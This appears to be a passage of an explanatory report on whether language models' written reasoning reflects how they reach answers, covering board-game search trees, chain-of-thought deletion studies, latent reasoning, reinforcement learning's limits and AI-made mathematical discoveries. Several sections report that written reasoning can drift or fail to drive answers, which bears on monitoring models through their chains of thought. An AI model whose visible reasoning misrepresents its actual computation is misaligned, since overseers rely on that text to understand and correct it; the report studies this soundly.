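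Brauer and colleagues could often read the intermediate values from the activations at the dots. For questions that asked for a fact plus a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, they also copied the activations at the dots from one question into another. This raised the first question's answer from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of answers to the second, so the dots carried the calculation. But these tasks take only a few steps and involve no backtracking. The activations also looked more like the model's ordinary single pass spread over many positions than like written step-by-step working, as expected from the limit that Pfau and colleagues described.

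Small models are therefore an unreliable guide to what large ones can do, and the error can go either way. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially about smaller open models, might not apply to the newest systems. The drift under reinforcement learning is the result most likely to carry over, because it follows from a reward that doesn't depend on the intermediate steps, and developers of large models use the same kind of reward. How far the text drifts will depend on how much the model relies on it to solve the problem. A model can solve a short problem in its activations while writing almost anything. When a problem takes many more dependent steps than the model has layers, the text has to carry results from one step to the next, though not necessarily in a form people can read.

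## Whether reasoning models act on the search they write

Large reasoning models mostly did not learn to write search from records of an algorithm's steps, so there is no algorithm to check their written steps against. The maze models could solve a maze after writing about a different one, so the options a model writes down may not affect its choice. Researchers can test whether they do by predicting the choice from the text, or by editing the text and seeing whether the choice changes.

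In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play a board game against each other. They turned the players' chains of thought into search trees and tested which parts of the trees mattered for the moves.

### Turning text into trees

The game was four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. Players take turns putting a piece on any empty cell, and the first to get four in a line wins. Chen and colleagues chose it partly because psychologists had already modeled how people plan in it. The reasoning models had also probably been trained on much less of it than of chess, so they would have fewer moves to recall.

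The tournament had 27 entrants, a few of which were the same model at different effort settings. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404 games. For 13 of the entrants, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the companies release only summaries of the chain of thought. The analysis therefore covers the other 14, which produced 9,696 readable traces.

GPT-5 then turned each trace into a tree of the moves the text explicitly considered. The player's candidate moves are at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. Each level is one *ply*, a single move by one side. To check its work, a person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. The two versions matched exactly in 75% of cases and agreed on the length of the longest line in 98.6%. When they differed, it was usually by a single move.

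Most trees were wide and shallow. In the hand-drawn ones, the average trace contained 5.7 first moves, 1.3 replies, and 1.2 moves beyond that. Across the 14 entrants, the longest line averaged 1.78 plies, with individual entrants' averages ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research estimated that people look 4 to 6 plies ahead, and that experts look further than beginners. The comparison is rough because the psychologists inferred people's trees from their moves, while Chen and colleagues could count only what a model wrote down.

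Entrants that wrote larger trees won more games. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, entered at both medium and high effort, and at high effort it wrote larger trees and won more often. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that searching more improves play. Since only the effort setting changed, the result is evidence that higher effort improves play. But higher effort also means more tokens, and the experiments with rows of dots showed that extra tokens can help whatever they contain.

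Breadth, the number of first moves considered, predicted how often an entrant won, but depth did not once the researchers had accounted for breadth. This doesn't rule out a modest benefit from depth, because there were so few entrants and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

### Four rules for choosing a move

The researchers next asked what kind of player would choose the moves that the models chose. They started with a formula, adapted from the research on people, that scores any position. It gives points for pieces near the center and for unblocked groups of two, three and four, and subtracts points for the opponent's. Then they compared four rules for turning the scores into a choice:

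- The *full-tree* rule scores the positions at the ends of the written lines and works backward, assuming that each side will pick its best option.
- The *myopic* rule scores the position right after each first move and ignores everything deeper.
- The *discounted* rule mixes the two. It gives weight γ to the value from deeper in the tree and 1 − γ to the immediate score.
- The *no-tree* rule ignores the text and scores every legal move.

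Suppose a player's text considers moves A and B, with two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the player.

| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Full-tree value | Myopic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 and 4 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |

Move A looks better at first, but the opponent has a strong reply. The full-tree rule accounts for that reply and selects B, while the myopic rule selects A. The discounted rule values A at 5 − 4γ and B at 3 − γ, so it switches from A to B when γ rises above two-thirds. The no-tree rule might select a move C that does not appear in the text.

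Each rule gives every move a probability proportional to *e* raised to the move's value under that rule, so the full-tree rule gives A a 27% chance and the myopic rule gives it 88%. If the player plays A, that turn counts in favor of the myopic rule. Chen and colleagues fitted the scoring weights separately for each rule and each entrant, then compared how well the rules predicted the moves. They dropped one entrant because it produced too few usable trees.

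### What the moves revealed

The myopic rule predicted the moves of all 13 remaining entrants better than the full-tree rule did. Only the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule on 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every entrant. For people, the psychologists had found that a rule with lookahead predicted moves better than a myopic one.

Every rule that used the written trees beat the no-tree rule, so the first moves listed in the text still helped predict which one the model would play.

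Chen and colleagues tested whether their method could tell the rules apart by generating artificial moves with each rule. The method identified the right rule for 12 of the 13 entrants. They also repeated the analysis with a more general scoring formula, in case the original one favored the myopic rule. The myopic rule still came out ahead, but γ was no longer close to zero for three entrants: 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.44 for the same model at medium effort, and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. These three may have made some use of their lookahead.

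A myopic player in this sense can still take account of what the opponent might do. If the opponent has three in a row with the fourth cell open, the position scores badly before anyone writes down the winning reply. Entrants whose moves gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games. In a game full of short-range threats, a good evaluation of the current position provides much of the same information as looking one move ahead.

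The comparison may also be biased toward the myopic rule. The hand-drawn trees contain 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so at least three-quarters of the first moves have no reply. The full-tree rule scores a move without a reply right after it is played, but scores a move with a reply after the opponent has answered, when the position usually looks worse. If a model writes out replies mainly for the moves it likes, the full-tree rule will give lower scores to the moves the model is about to choose, even if the model uses its lookahead well. The formula's weight for whose turn it is can correct some of this, but perhaps not all.

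### Deleting parts of the search

The second experiment avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on scores. For three of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each paragraph of a trace by its role and by the moves it considered. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the model its edited trace, and asked for a move straight away. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, so that the model couldn't just repeat it. The table shows how often each model's move changed.

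| Other paragraphs deleted | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Everything about the rejected move with the most text | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but with paragraphs that consider only first moves put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but with paragraphs that consider only replies also put back | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

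The text a model wrote about its chosen move clearly affected whether it played that move. But with all of that text removed, the models still made the same move 40% to 68% of the time. They may have found the move again from their description of the board, which they still had, or computed it in their layers.

Deleting a rejected move made almost no difference, but this would also happen if the models were genuinely comparing moves, because removing a worse option doesn't change which one is best.

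The last two rows matter most for lookahead. In both, paragraphs that mixed first moves with replies stayed deleted, as did paragraphs about anything deeper than replies. The models still made their original move more than 95% of the time, so a few remarks about the first move were usually enough by the time a model had to answer.

### What the answer needs and what the text needed

The deletions came after the model had finished thinking, and it could then write at most 64 more tokens. Suppose one paragraph works out that move A forces a win four plies later, and the next says only that A looks very strong. If a researcher deletes the first paragraph, the model can still choose A because of the second, even though it wrote the second because of the lookahead in the first. The experiment can therefore show which parts of the finished text the answer depends on, but not how the later parts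 depended on the earlier ones.

This distinction also matters beyond board games. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) edited the chains of thought of four open reasoning models on mathematics problems and made the models answer immediately. Replacing the chain with filler cut accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on a standard problem set, and by 82 points for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on a competition paper. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling ruins a proof, but the model only needs to find the sentence that gives the answer.

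Cutting the chain short had the expected effect. Given only the first half of its chain on the competition problems, Qwen3-32B got 33% right, and the correct answer had already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. Given three-quarters of the chain, it got 60% right, and the correct answer had already appeared for 68%.

He and colleagues also prove a limit that applies however a developer trains the model. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it. Running a model a fixed number of times is such a computation, and so

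accuracy with the chain replaced ≤ ceiling of the task,

as long as the replacement doesn't depend on what the chain contained. If a model does better than the ceiling with its own chain, the difference must come from the content of the chain.

In one task, an object can be in any of 60 orientations, and the model reads a list of rotations and has to give the final orientation. With its chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler in place of the chain, or with no chain, no model exceeded 3%, and guessing would give 1.7%. The task requires the state tracking that a long search depends on, though it doesn't involve comparing alternatives.

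To find out whether lookahead shapes the rest of the text, researchers would have to edit the text partway through and let the model continue. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to remove a sentence, have the model write the rest again many times, and measure how the answers change. *Thought Branches* (2025) adds that a deleted idea often comes back a few sentences later, so a single deletion can make an important idea look useless. It proposes counting only the continuations in which the idea never returns.

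Chen and colleagues did not run such a test on lookahead, but their prediction results provide partial evidence. If the deeper lines had shaped what the models wrote about their first moves, the models should have avoided moves with strong replies more often than the myopic rule predicts, and mostly they didn't. The two experiments have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion, that these models compared first moves in their written search but made little use of the lines beyond them.

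That conclusion covers one game and 14 entrants from 2025 or earlier. It may not hold for newer models, or for models whose developers hide their chains of thought.

Another test is to change only the conclusion of a text. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) did this with a model that makes navigation decisions, keeping the reasoning plausible but reversing the direction it arrived at. The model's performance collapsed almost as badly as when an unrelated fixed text was inserted. The paper concludes that the model follows the reasoning and doesn't just copy words such as "left" and "right". The first claim is plausible, but the test doesn't rule out copying, because a model that copied the last direction it read would fail in the same way.

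### When a model changes course

Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" are the most recognizable signs of written search. If a model wrote them purely out of habit, they would appear as often when its answer was already settled as when it was still open.

Boppana and colleagues tested this with the classifiers they had trained to read a model's answer from its activations. On exam questions that mostly require recall, DeepSeek-R1 changed course in 4.5% of steps in ordinary responses, but in only 2.0% when the classifier was at least 90% confident of the answer throughout. Changes of course are therefore more common when the model is uncertain, but many also occur when it isn't. For example, when asked what people meant by "New World Order", the model went through the four options three times, even though the classifier was confident of its answer from the start.

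The timing was less clear. On these questions, DeepSeek-R1's written reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in its activations, as if the text described a change that had already happened, while GPT-OSS's tended to come before the shift. Both patterns depended heavily on how many steps the researchers allowed between the two events.

Changing course also helps less often than the most famous examples suggest. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces and found that models rarely switched strategy partway through, did not switch more often as training went on, and seldom became more accurate when they switched. But forcing a switch when the model was uncertain reliably raised accuracy.

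According to *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), some models consistently backtrack more if their chain of thought begins with "Okay" or "Alright". The extra checking helps them with sums such as 6 + 3 in base 7 (which is 12) but hurts them on simple factual questions. Without intervention, they checked too much on the factual questions and too little on the sums.

This is what one would expect of a skill a model learned by imitation. A word unrelated to the problem can determine whether the model backtracks, which suggests habit. But the backtracking, once it starts, helps the model on problems that need it.

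Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, found a similar difference between good and bad exploration. They had GPT-5 label about 411,000 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 mathematics problems. After a tentative idea, the models more often checked their progress or re-examined the problem in correct solutions, and more often kept calculating or stopped in wrong ones. This is only a correlation, and easier problems might produce both better exploration and more right answers.

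Experiments by Zhao and colleagues give more direct evidence of the cause. When they deleted the least influential half of the reasoning steps, the large model Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy, but it lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the most influential steps. They also found a direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of step. Pushing the activations along this direction could make a model rely on a step it had been ignoring, even if it contained a planted error, and pushing them the other way could make it ignore a step it had been using. Whether a written check has any effect therefore depends on how the model processes it.

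### Search without words

A model can also do something like a search without writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons by repeatedly passing its activations through the same four layers. Its developers varied the number of rounds during training, so its final layers can turn the activations into an answer after any round. This let Cui and Ye record the answer the model would have given after each of 30 rounds.

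They gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions, with the four options in 25 different orders. Typically, the model first spread its probability over all the options and then began to favor one. For example, when a question mentioned that starfish aren't fish and asked how biologists classify them, the model first leaned toward "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three rounds, then another led for at least three rounds and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. The abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with 33% if it were picked at random from the three wrong answers. When the model backtracked, it moved to the correct answer 52% of the time.

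Cui and Ye found that cases with backtracking were 34% more accurate than the rest. If that is a relative gain, as it probably is, the model was right roughly 52% of the time when it backtracked and 39% when it didn't. They conclude that revising makes the model more accurate, but they compared different cases and never tested what happens when a revision is blocked. Some questions may have had a tempting wrong answer that the model could overcome in a few more rounds.

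The study also included a true experiment, in which the researchers kept the questions but replaced the wrong answers with obviously unrelated ones. The model's probabilities took 54% more rounds to settle with the plausible wrong answers than with the unrelated ones. (The paper's abstract describes this as a 54% reduction for the easy version, but 54% more rounds for the hard version means only about 35% fewer for the easy one.) When the researchers removed the correct answer, the model stayed uncertain through all 30 rounds.

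The model thus spends longer on harder choices, as a searcher would, but so would many simpler processes. For example, a ball rolling over uneven ground takes longer to settle when two hollows are almost equally deep, even though it isn't comparing them. The question also supplied the four options, so the model didn't have to generate any.

Results from two other designs call for more caution. Coconut and CODI reason in silent steps, feeding their activations back in place of written tokens. Earlier researchers had argued that Coconut explores many branches of a logic puzzle at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained small versions of both models and cut their silent steps short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answers with no silent steps. A model with the same training did about as well when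 it answered immediately, so their advantage over ordinary models came from the training data.

On arithmetic word problems, the silent steps did matter. In one problem, about the total time spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, the researchers could read 30, 40 and finally 70 from successive steps. When the models answered correctly, the researchers could recover a complete standard solution 65% to 93% of the time. These solutions showed a calculation in the right order, with no sign of competing branches. The models may still search while reading the question, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, but silent steps alone are no better evidence of search than written ones.

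### How much of a search

As in the maze and dot experiments, a model can write out a search without using it to reach its answer, or search without writing out the steps. Most cases fall between a full search and none, and they differ in more than one way.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) covers the low end, with small models trained to play tic-tac-toe. Reinforcement learning made them much better at finding the best move, but the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn as a grid instead of described in words. On boards that were rotations or mirror images of each other, it chose matching moves only about 57% of the time. Some positions have several equally good moves, so a mismatch isn't always a mistake. Still, the results suggest that the model relied heavily on how the prompt presented the board. Its activations also distinguished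 legal boards from impossible ones perfectly, yet it played on the impossible ones as if they were legal, which shows that a model can hold information useful for judging a position without acting on it.

In the four-in-a-row study, γ measures one aspect of how far a player searches. A player with γ at 0 compares only the positions right after its own moves, while a player with γ at 1 relies entirely on the positions at the ends of its lines. GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort had a γ of either almost 0 or 0.44, depending on the scoring formula. Breadth is another aspect. If a player ranks 5.7 first moves correctly, picking the best one rather than a random one is worth log₂ 5.7, or about 2.5 bits of optimization.

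The rest of the selection happens before the comparison, when an entrant picks a few empty cells as candidates and ignores the others. Chen and colleagues found that for entrants that considered only a few moves, the list of candidates largely predicted the choice. A model can learn to propose sensible moves by imitation, without comparing them.

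## Whether learning from human text limits what a model can find

If a model learned from people which moves to consider, it might seem that it could never find a move that people wouldn't have considered. The same reasoning would apply to proofs, drugs and computer attacks. People who believe in a limit of this kind may be making any of three claims:

- Training a model to predict text stops rewarding improvement once the model reaches human level.
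- A model that only imitates can't do better than the people it imitates.
- Reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what imitation already gave it.

### Predicting a list of primes

The claim about prediction training is the easiest to refute. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Suppose one line reads 8,633, 89, 97. Whoever wrote it picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy. A model predicting the line from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict 89, which is much harder.

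Training rewards a model for learning to do this. If a model can predict only that the next number is a two-digit prime, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over 21 candidates, which gives about 4.4 bits of prediction error. A model that can factor has almost no error. With longer primes, the task soon becomes harder than anything people can do, but training still rewards it.

Much ordinary text has the same structure. In the results section of a scientific paper, researchers report what they observed in an experiment, but a model has to predict those results from the description of the method. Writers also spend hours on text that a model has to predict one token at a time, with a single pass through its layers for each token.

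Most critics of the essay accept this much but object to its further claim that the models' task is harder than being a human. Yudkowsky concludes from this claim that it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking as humans do. One reviewer replied that the task of being a human has no upper limit either, since more intelligent people are better at predicting what happens and at achieving their goals.

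A more important reply is that the difficulty of a task doesn't show how well a trained system will do it. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, and each sees the other's move in advance, but in an unbreakable code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, so in one sense the game is harder than most of mathematics. But a system trained on it would guess and win a third of the time. Yudkowsky makes no stronger claim about the primes, and says GPT obviously won't factor the product of two large ones.

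A better predictor doesn't necessarily produce better output. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes. When she plays you, she makes those mistakes, though she may be much cleverer than you.

The list of primes is an exception because its author had an easier way to get the answers than the reader has. A model that could continue the list from a new product would produce factors that the author couldn't have worked out from the product alone. Predictors can therefore surpass the people they learn from when those people wrote down answers they had measured, looked up or built into the question, but no such text exists for an unsolved problem in mathematics.

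### Better than any of its teachers

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, argues that a model predicting human text can be expected to match the most capable people at best. If a user asks for something that no human could write, the most likely author is another AI. The model would then predict what that AI would write, and that AI might not be safe.

A model trained to imitate people can outperform each of them, as the 2024 paper *Transcendence* demonstrated with chess. Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict the moves in games between human players rated no higher than a set limit. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500.

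They did so only when the researchers turned down the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely move. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the others make a dozen different mistakes. A model that picks each move as often as the players do finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most likely move finds it every time. This works like a vote in which the best move wins because the other votes are split among many different mistakes.

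Voting didn't enable the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 to surpass them, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety in the data. Voting also fails when most players make the same mistake. In the earlier example, 60% of the club players castled and 2% found a winning sacrifice, so a model that always chose the most likely move would castle every time and miss the sacrifice.

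An imitator can therefore do better than its sources, but the gain from voting is modest and doesn't extend to ideas that almost nobody has. Finding a rare idea like the sacrifice takes many samples and some way to recognize the good one. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks supplies both during training, and researchers have disagreed since 2025 about what the model gains from it.

### Success within k attempts

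The argument depends on how one counts success. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

The chance that a model solves a problem at least once is p for a single attempt and rises with more attempts, so it can be high even when p is small. If p is 1%, the chance is 92% over 256 attempts.

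*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few. With more attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

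A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| | Solves A | Solves B | Average, 1 attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training made the model much more reliable on problem A, but the model no longer found the solution to problem B that it had occasionally found before. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. They found that the original models already assigned a reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained models wrote. By contrast, training on a stronger model's output could teach new ways of reasoning.

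The original model might get a few answers right by luck in hundreds of attempts, so the researchers read its reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. Luck is even less of a concern in programming, because a guess almost never passes every test.

Memorization is harder to rule out. Many of the mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models, which Wu and colleagues found could complete test questions from memory. If a model produced a memorized solution once in 200 attempts, it would look like a rare success at reasoning. But the same pattern appeared with a Llama model and on recent programming problems, so memorization probably isn't the whole explanation.

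The bigger difficulty is defining what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, so they stop at about a thousand. By that standard, a model that goes from solving a problem once in a thousand attempts to solving it every time has no new ability. But that improvement amounts to about 10 bits of optimization power, and users no longer have to pick the one good attempt out of a thousand.

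### Problems gained and problems lost

In 2026 several papers looked at why the trained models fall behind. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame the way developers spend the training. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, their name for training on checkable tasks.)

In a typical setup, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds and the true success rate is about one in eight, the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, but it still makes the model more likely to produce the solutions it already produces most often. Most of the training goes to problems like this.

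The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7% when it had one attempt at each problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% when it had 256. The last three-quarters of the training therefore did little except narrow what the model could find.

That average also includes some gains. Early in training, the model became able to solve a number of problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number. The researchers then trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Its pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult test sets. Since every attempt in this training was wrong, the training could only make wrong attempts less likely, which made other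 attempts more likely.

This is good evidence that a falling pass@256 doesn't rule out new abilities, but weaker evidence that the abilities were new. Some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably solved only rarely, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that training can leave a model unable to solve problems it could sometimes solve before. It proposes that developers treat keeping rare solutions, making common ones reliable and discovering new ones as separate goals, because the usual reward mainly makes common solutions reliable. Losing rare solutions matters for search in particular, because repeated attempts and a good checker can turn a rare correct answer into a success.

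*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked for new abilities inside the network. It tracked internal features, which are patterns of activation that researchers can often interpret, and scored how strongly each was involved in reasoning. Most of the features that training strengthened were already in the original model. But 13 began with scores indistinguishable from zero and rose steadily, and the paper concludes that training appears to have built these from scratch. A score of zero could also mean that a feature existed but did something else, in which case training gave it a new use.

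### When likelier becomes new

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an account that makes much of this dispute unnecessary. Gains on each step multiply over a long solution, as in the earlier example of five proofs in a row, so training that makes each step more reliable can let a model complete solutions that the original model never would have.

Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds about once in 56 million attempts. If it improves to 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13, and its pass@256 goes from practically zero to practically 100%. Even by the standard that Yue and colleagues use, the model has gained a new ability, although it has learned no new kind of step.

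On short problems, "existing solutions became more likely" and "the model gained an ability" are competing descriptions, but on long problems both can be true. The test sets in these studies consist mostly of problems that the original models could already sometimes solve, so we would expect to see little that is new.

The experiments are also small, mostly using open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a narrow set of training problems. Yue and colleagues say their findings concern current methods, and suggest that larger-scale training, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might do better.

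### Answers that nobody had written down

By late 2026, AI models had solved problems whose answers no human text contained. One of the clearest cases concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch asked whether one can always get from any corner of a polytope to any other along at most n − d edges, where n is the number of faces and d the number of dimensions. A cube has 6 faces and 3 dimensions, so the limit is 3 edges, which is the distance between its opposite corners.

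In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polytope that needs about 5% more edges than Hirsch's formula allows. The *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, which says that the number of edges never grows faster than some polynomial in n and d, remained open. The mathematician Gil Kalai had run a public group project that tried to prove or disprove it. Kalai (2026) recounts in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released an AI-written disproof on November 24, 2026, along with a proof of another conjecture that he had posed for a later group project.

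The model couldn't have got the answer by adopting the majority view in its sources. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that before the disproof, some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, others expected it to be false, and most wouldn't bet either way. Huiberts also reports that the smallest polytope in the construction has a number of dimensions written as a 1 followed by ten quintillion zeros, so the model couldn't have found a counterexample by trying shapes one at a time, and if it searched, it searched through arguments.

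The other case concerns two basic tasks in computing. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. (The puzzle that Pfau and colleagues taught to a model writing dots is a variant.) The textbook method takes about n² steps. The second is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of n points, which takes about n³ steps. In decades of work, nobody had improved either exponent. Many researchers had come to assume that no such improvement was possible, and had used that assumption to build a theory of which problems are hard.

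*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) presents algorithms that lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, and the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified, strengthened and extended it. The savings are tiny in practice. Ignoring constant factors, 3SUM on a million numbers would take about 1% fewer steps, and the list would need about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers for the work to halve. But the result disproves the assumption that no such improvement existed.

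The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. A nearly perfect score shows that a model can match experts across many specialties, which no single expert can do. But mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers, so the score doesn't show that the model can find what experts can't.

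### Old parts in a new arrangement

The new algorithm builds on older results. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a fast way to multiply certain long, thin tables of numbers, using an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage had found a year earlier. Solving 3SUM requires only a few entries of the result, so Claude's algorithm skips the operations in Coppersmith's method that contribute only to unwanted entries. Existing theorems then turn this reduction in work into faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest routes. Researchers had proved these theorems mostly to show that other problems were hard.

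Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same general idea without success, using a better-known set of identities, among others. Schönhage's identity happens to have the right structure. The main ingredients were all published, but the way the algorithm modifies Coppersmith's method was new, and two leading experts had not found it.

An earlier result followed the same pattern. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and proposed a limit. An OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it. According to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*, the ideas came from algebraic number theory. Specialists in that field knew them well but were surprised that they were relevant to geometry.

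A model that learned from everyone's writing might surpass any one writer by combining ideas from many writers. People have tried only a few of the enormous number of ways to combine known ideas, which suggests that a limit set by human knowledge is much weaker than it sounds.

### What is public about how the models worked

The 3SUM discovery reportedly came while an Anthropic employee was using an internal research model to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to check and improve some constructions that rely on a problem related to 3SUM being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm, first for typical inputs and then for all of them. The session used 16 million output tokens and no human input.

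In October 2026, OpenAI released a larger batch of 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and followed one fixed procedure for most of them.

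If each family answers one of those problems, the model succeeded on about 9%. The three hours apply only to the successes, so if the failures took as long, each family took closer to 32 hours. That is still very little for a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI's earlier set of ten major results cost even less, about $2,000 in tokens altogether, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success, and one of its researchers said it could have spent far more on each.

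OpenAI said that nearly every paper in the October batch came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that outsiders can't confirm this until they can run the model themselves. Engadget also reports that OpenAI didn't release its prompts, although *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a line from one, telling the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

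Far less is known about how the Hirsch disproof was produced. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the model used, what instructions it received or how much OpenAI's researchers guided it.

OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning for the October results. Mowshowitz infers from the reasoning that much of the effort went into checking, as one would expect from a system that generates ideas and discards the bad ones. But a summary is an even weaker guide to what happened inside a model than the full chain of thought.

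### The comparison that is missing

These results show that today's AI systems can go beyond what people have found, but not that a pure imitator could, because these systems aren't pure imitators. For example, OpenAI lists reinforcement learning among the main ingredients of GPT-6 Astra. To learn what imitation contributed, someone would have to test versions of these models from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, and none of these accounts reports such a test.

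This test would be hard to run. Yue and colleagues allowed each attempt up to 16,384 tokens, and the 3SUM session was almost a thousand times as long. Suppose an original model got through each stretch of 16,384 tokens without a fatal mistake 99% of the time. It would finish a session as long as the 3SUM one about once in 18,000 attempts, each using 16 million tokens. At 99.9% per stretch, it would finish more than a third of the time. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a model that notices its mistakes can recover from some of them. Still, a modest gain in reliability could determine whether a model makes a discovery at all, and nobody could tell from the discovery how much of the underlying skill came from human text.

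There is some reason to doubt that imitation alone would have been enough to prove open problems. Millidge used the example of a textbook from the year 2100 to argue that a more accurate imitator of today's writing gives more accurate versions of today's guesses. People writing about a famous open problem mostly produce partial results, failed attempts and surveys, so an accurate predictor of that writing should usually respond to a request for a proof with more of the same. A model that returns correct proofs for a good share of such requests is doing something other than imitation, even if it learned every step from people.

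One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay wrote in the 2020s that it already no longer mattered in practice what a model trained only to predict human text could do, since developers were adding synthetic data and other kinds of training. That seems right for the systems that companies now build. A developer who wants to rely on the limits of imitation would have to leave out the later training and would lose much of what makes the models useful.

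## How the quality of evaluation sets the strength of a written search

A model that has learned good steps from people must still combine enough of them to solve a hard problem. How much work this takes depends on how often the model proposes a right step and how well it recognizes a wrong one. A small calculation shows that recognizing wrong steps matters more than one might expect.

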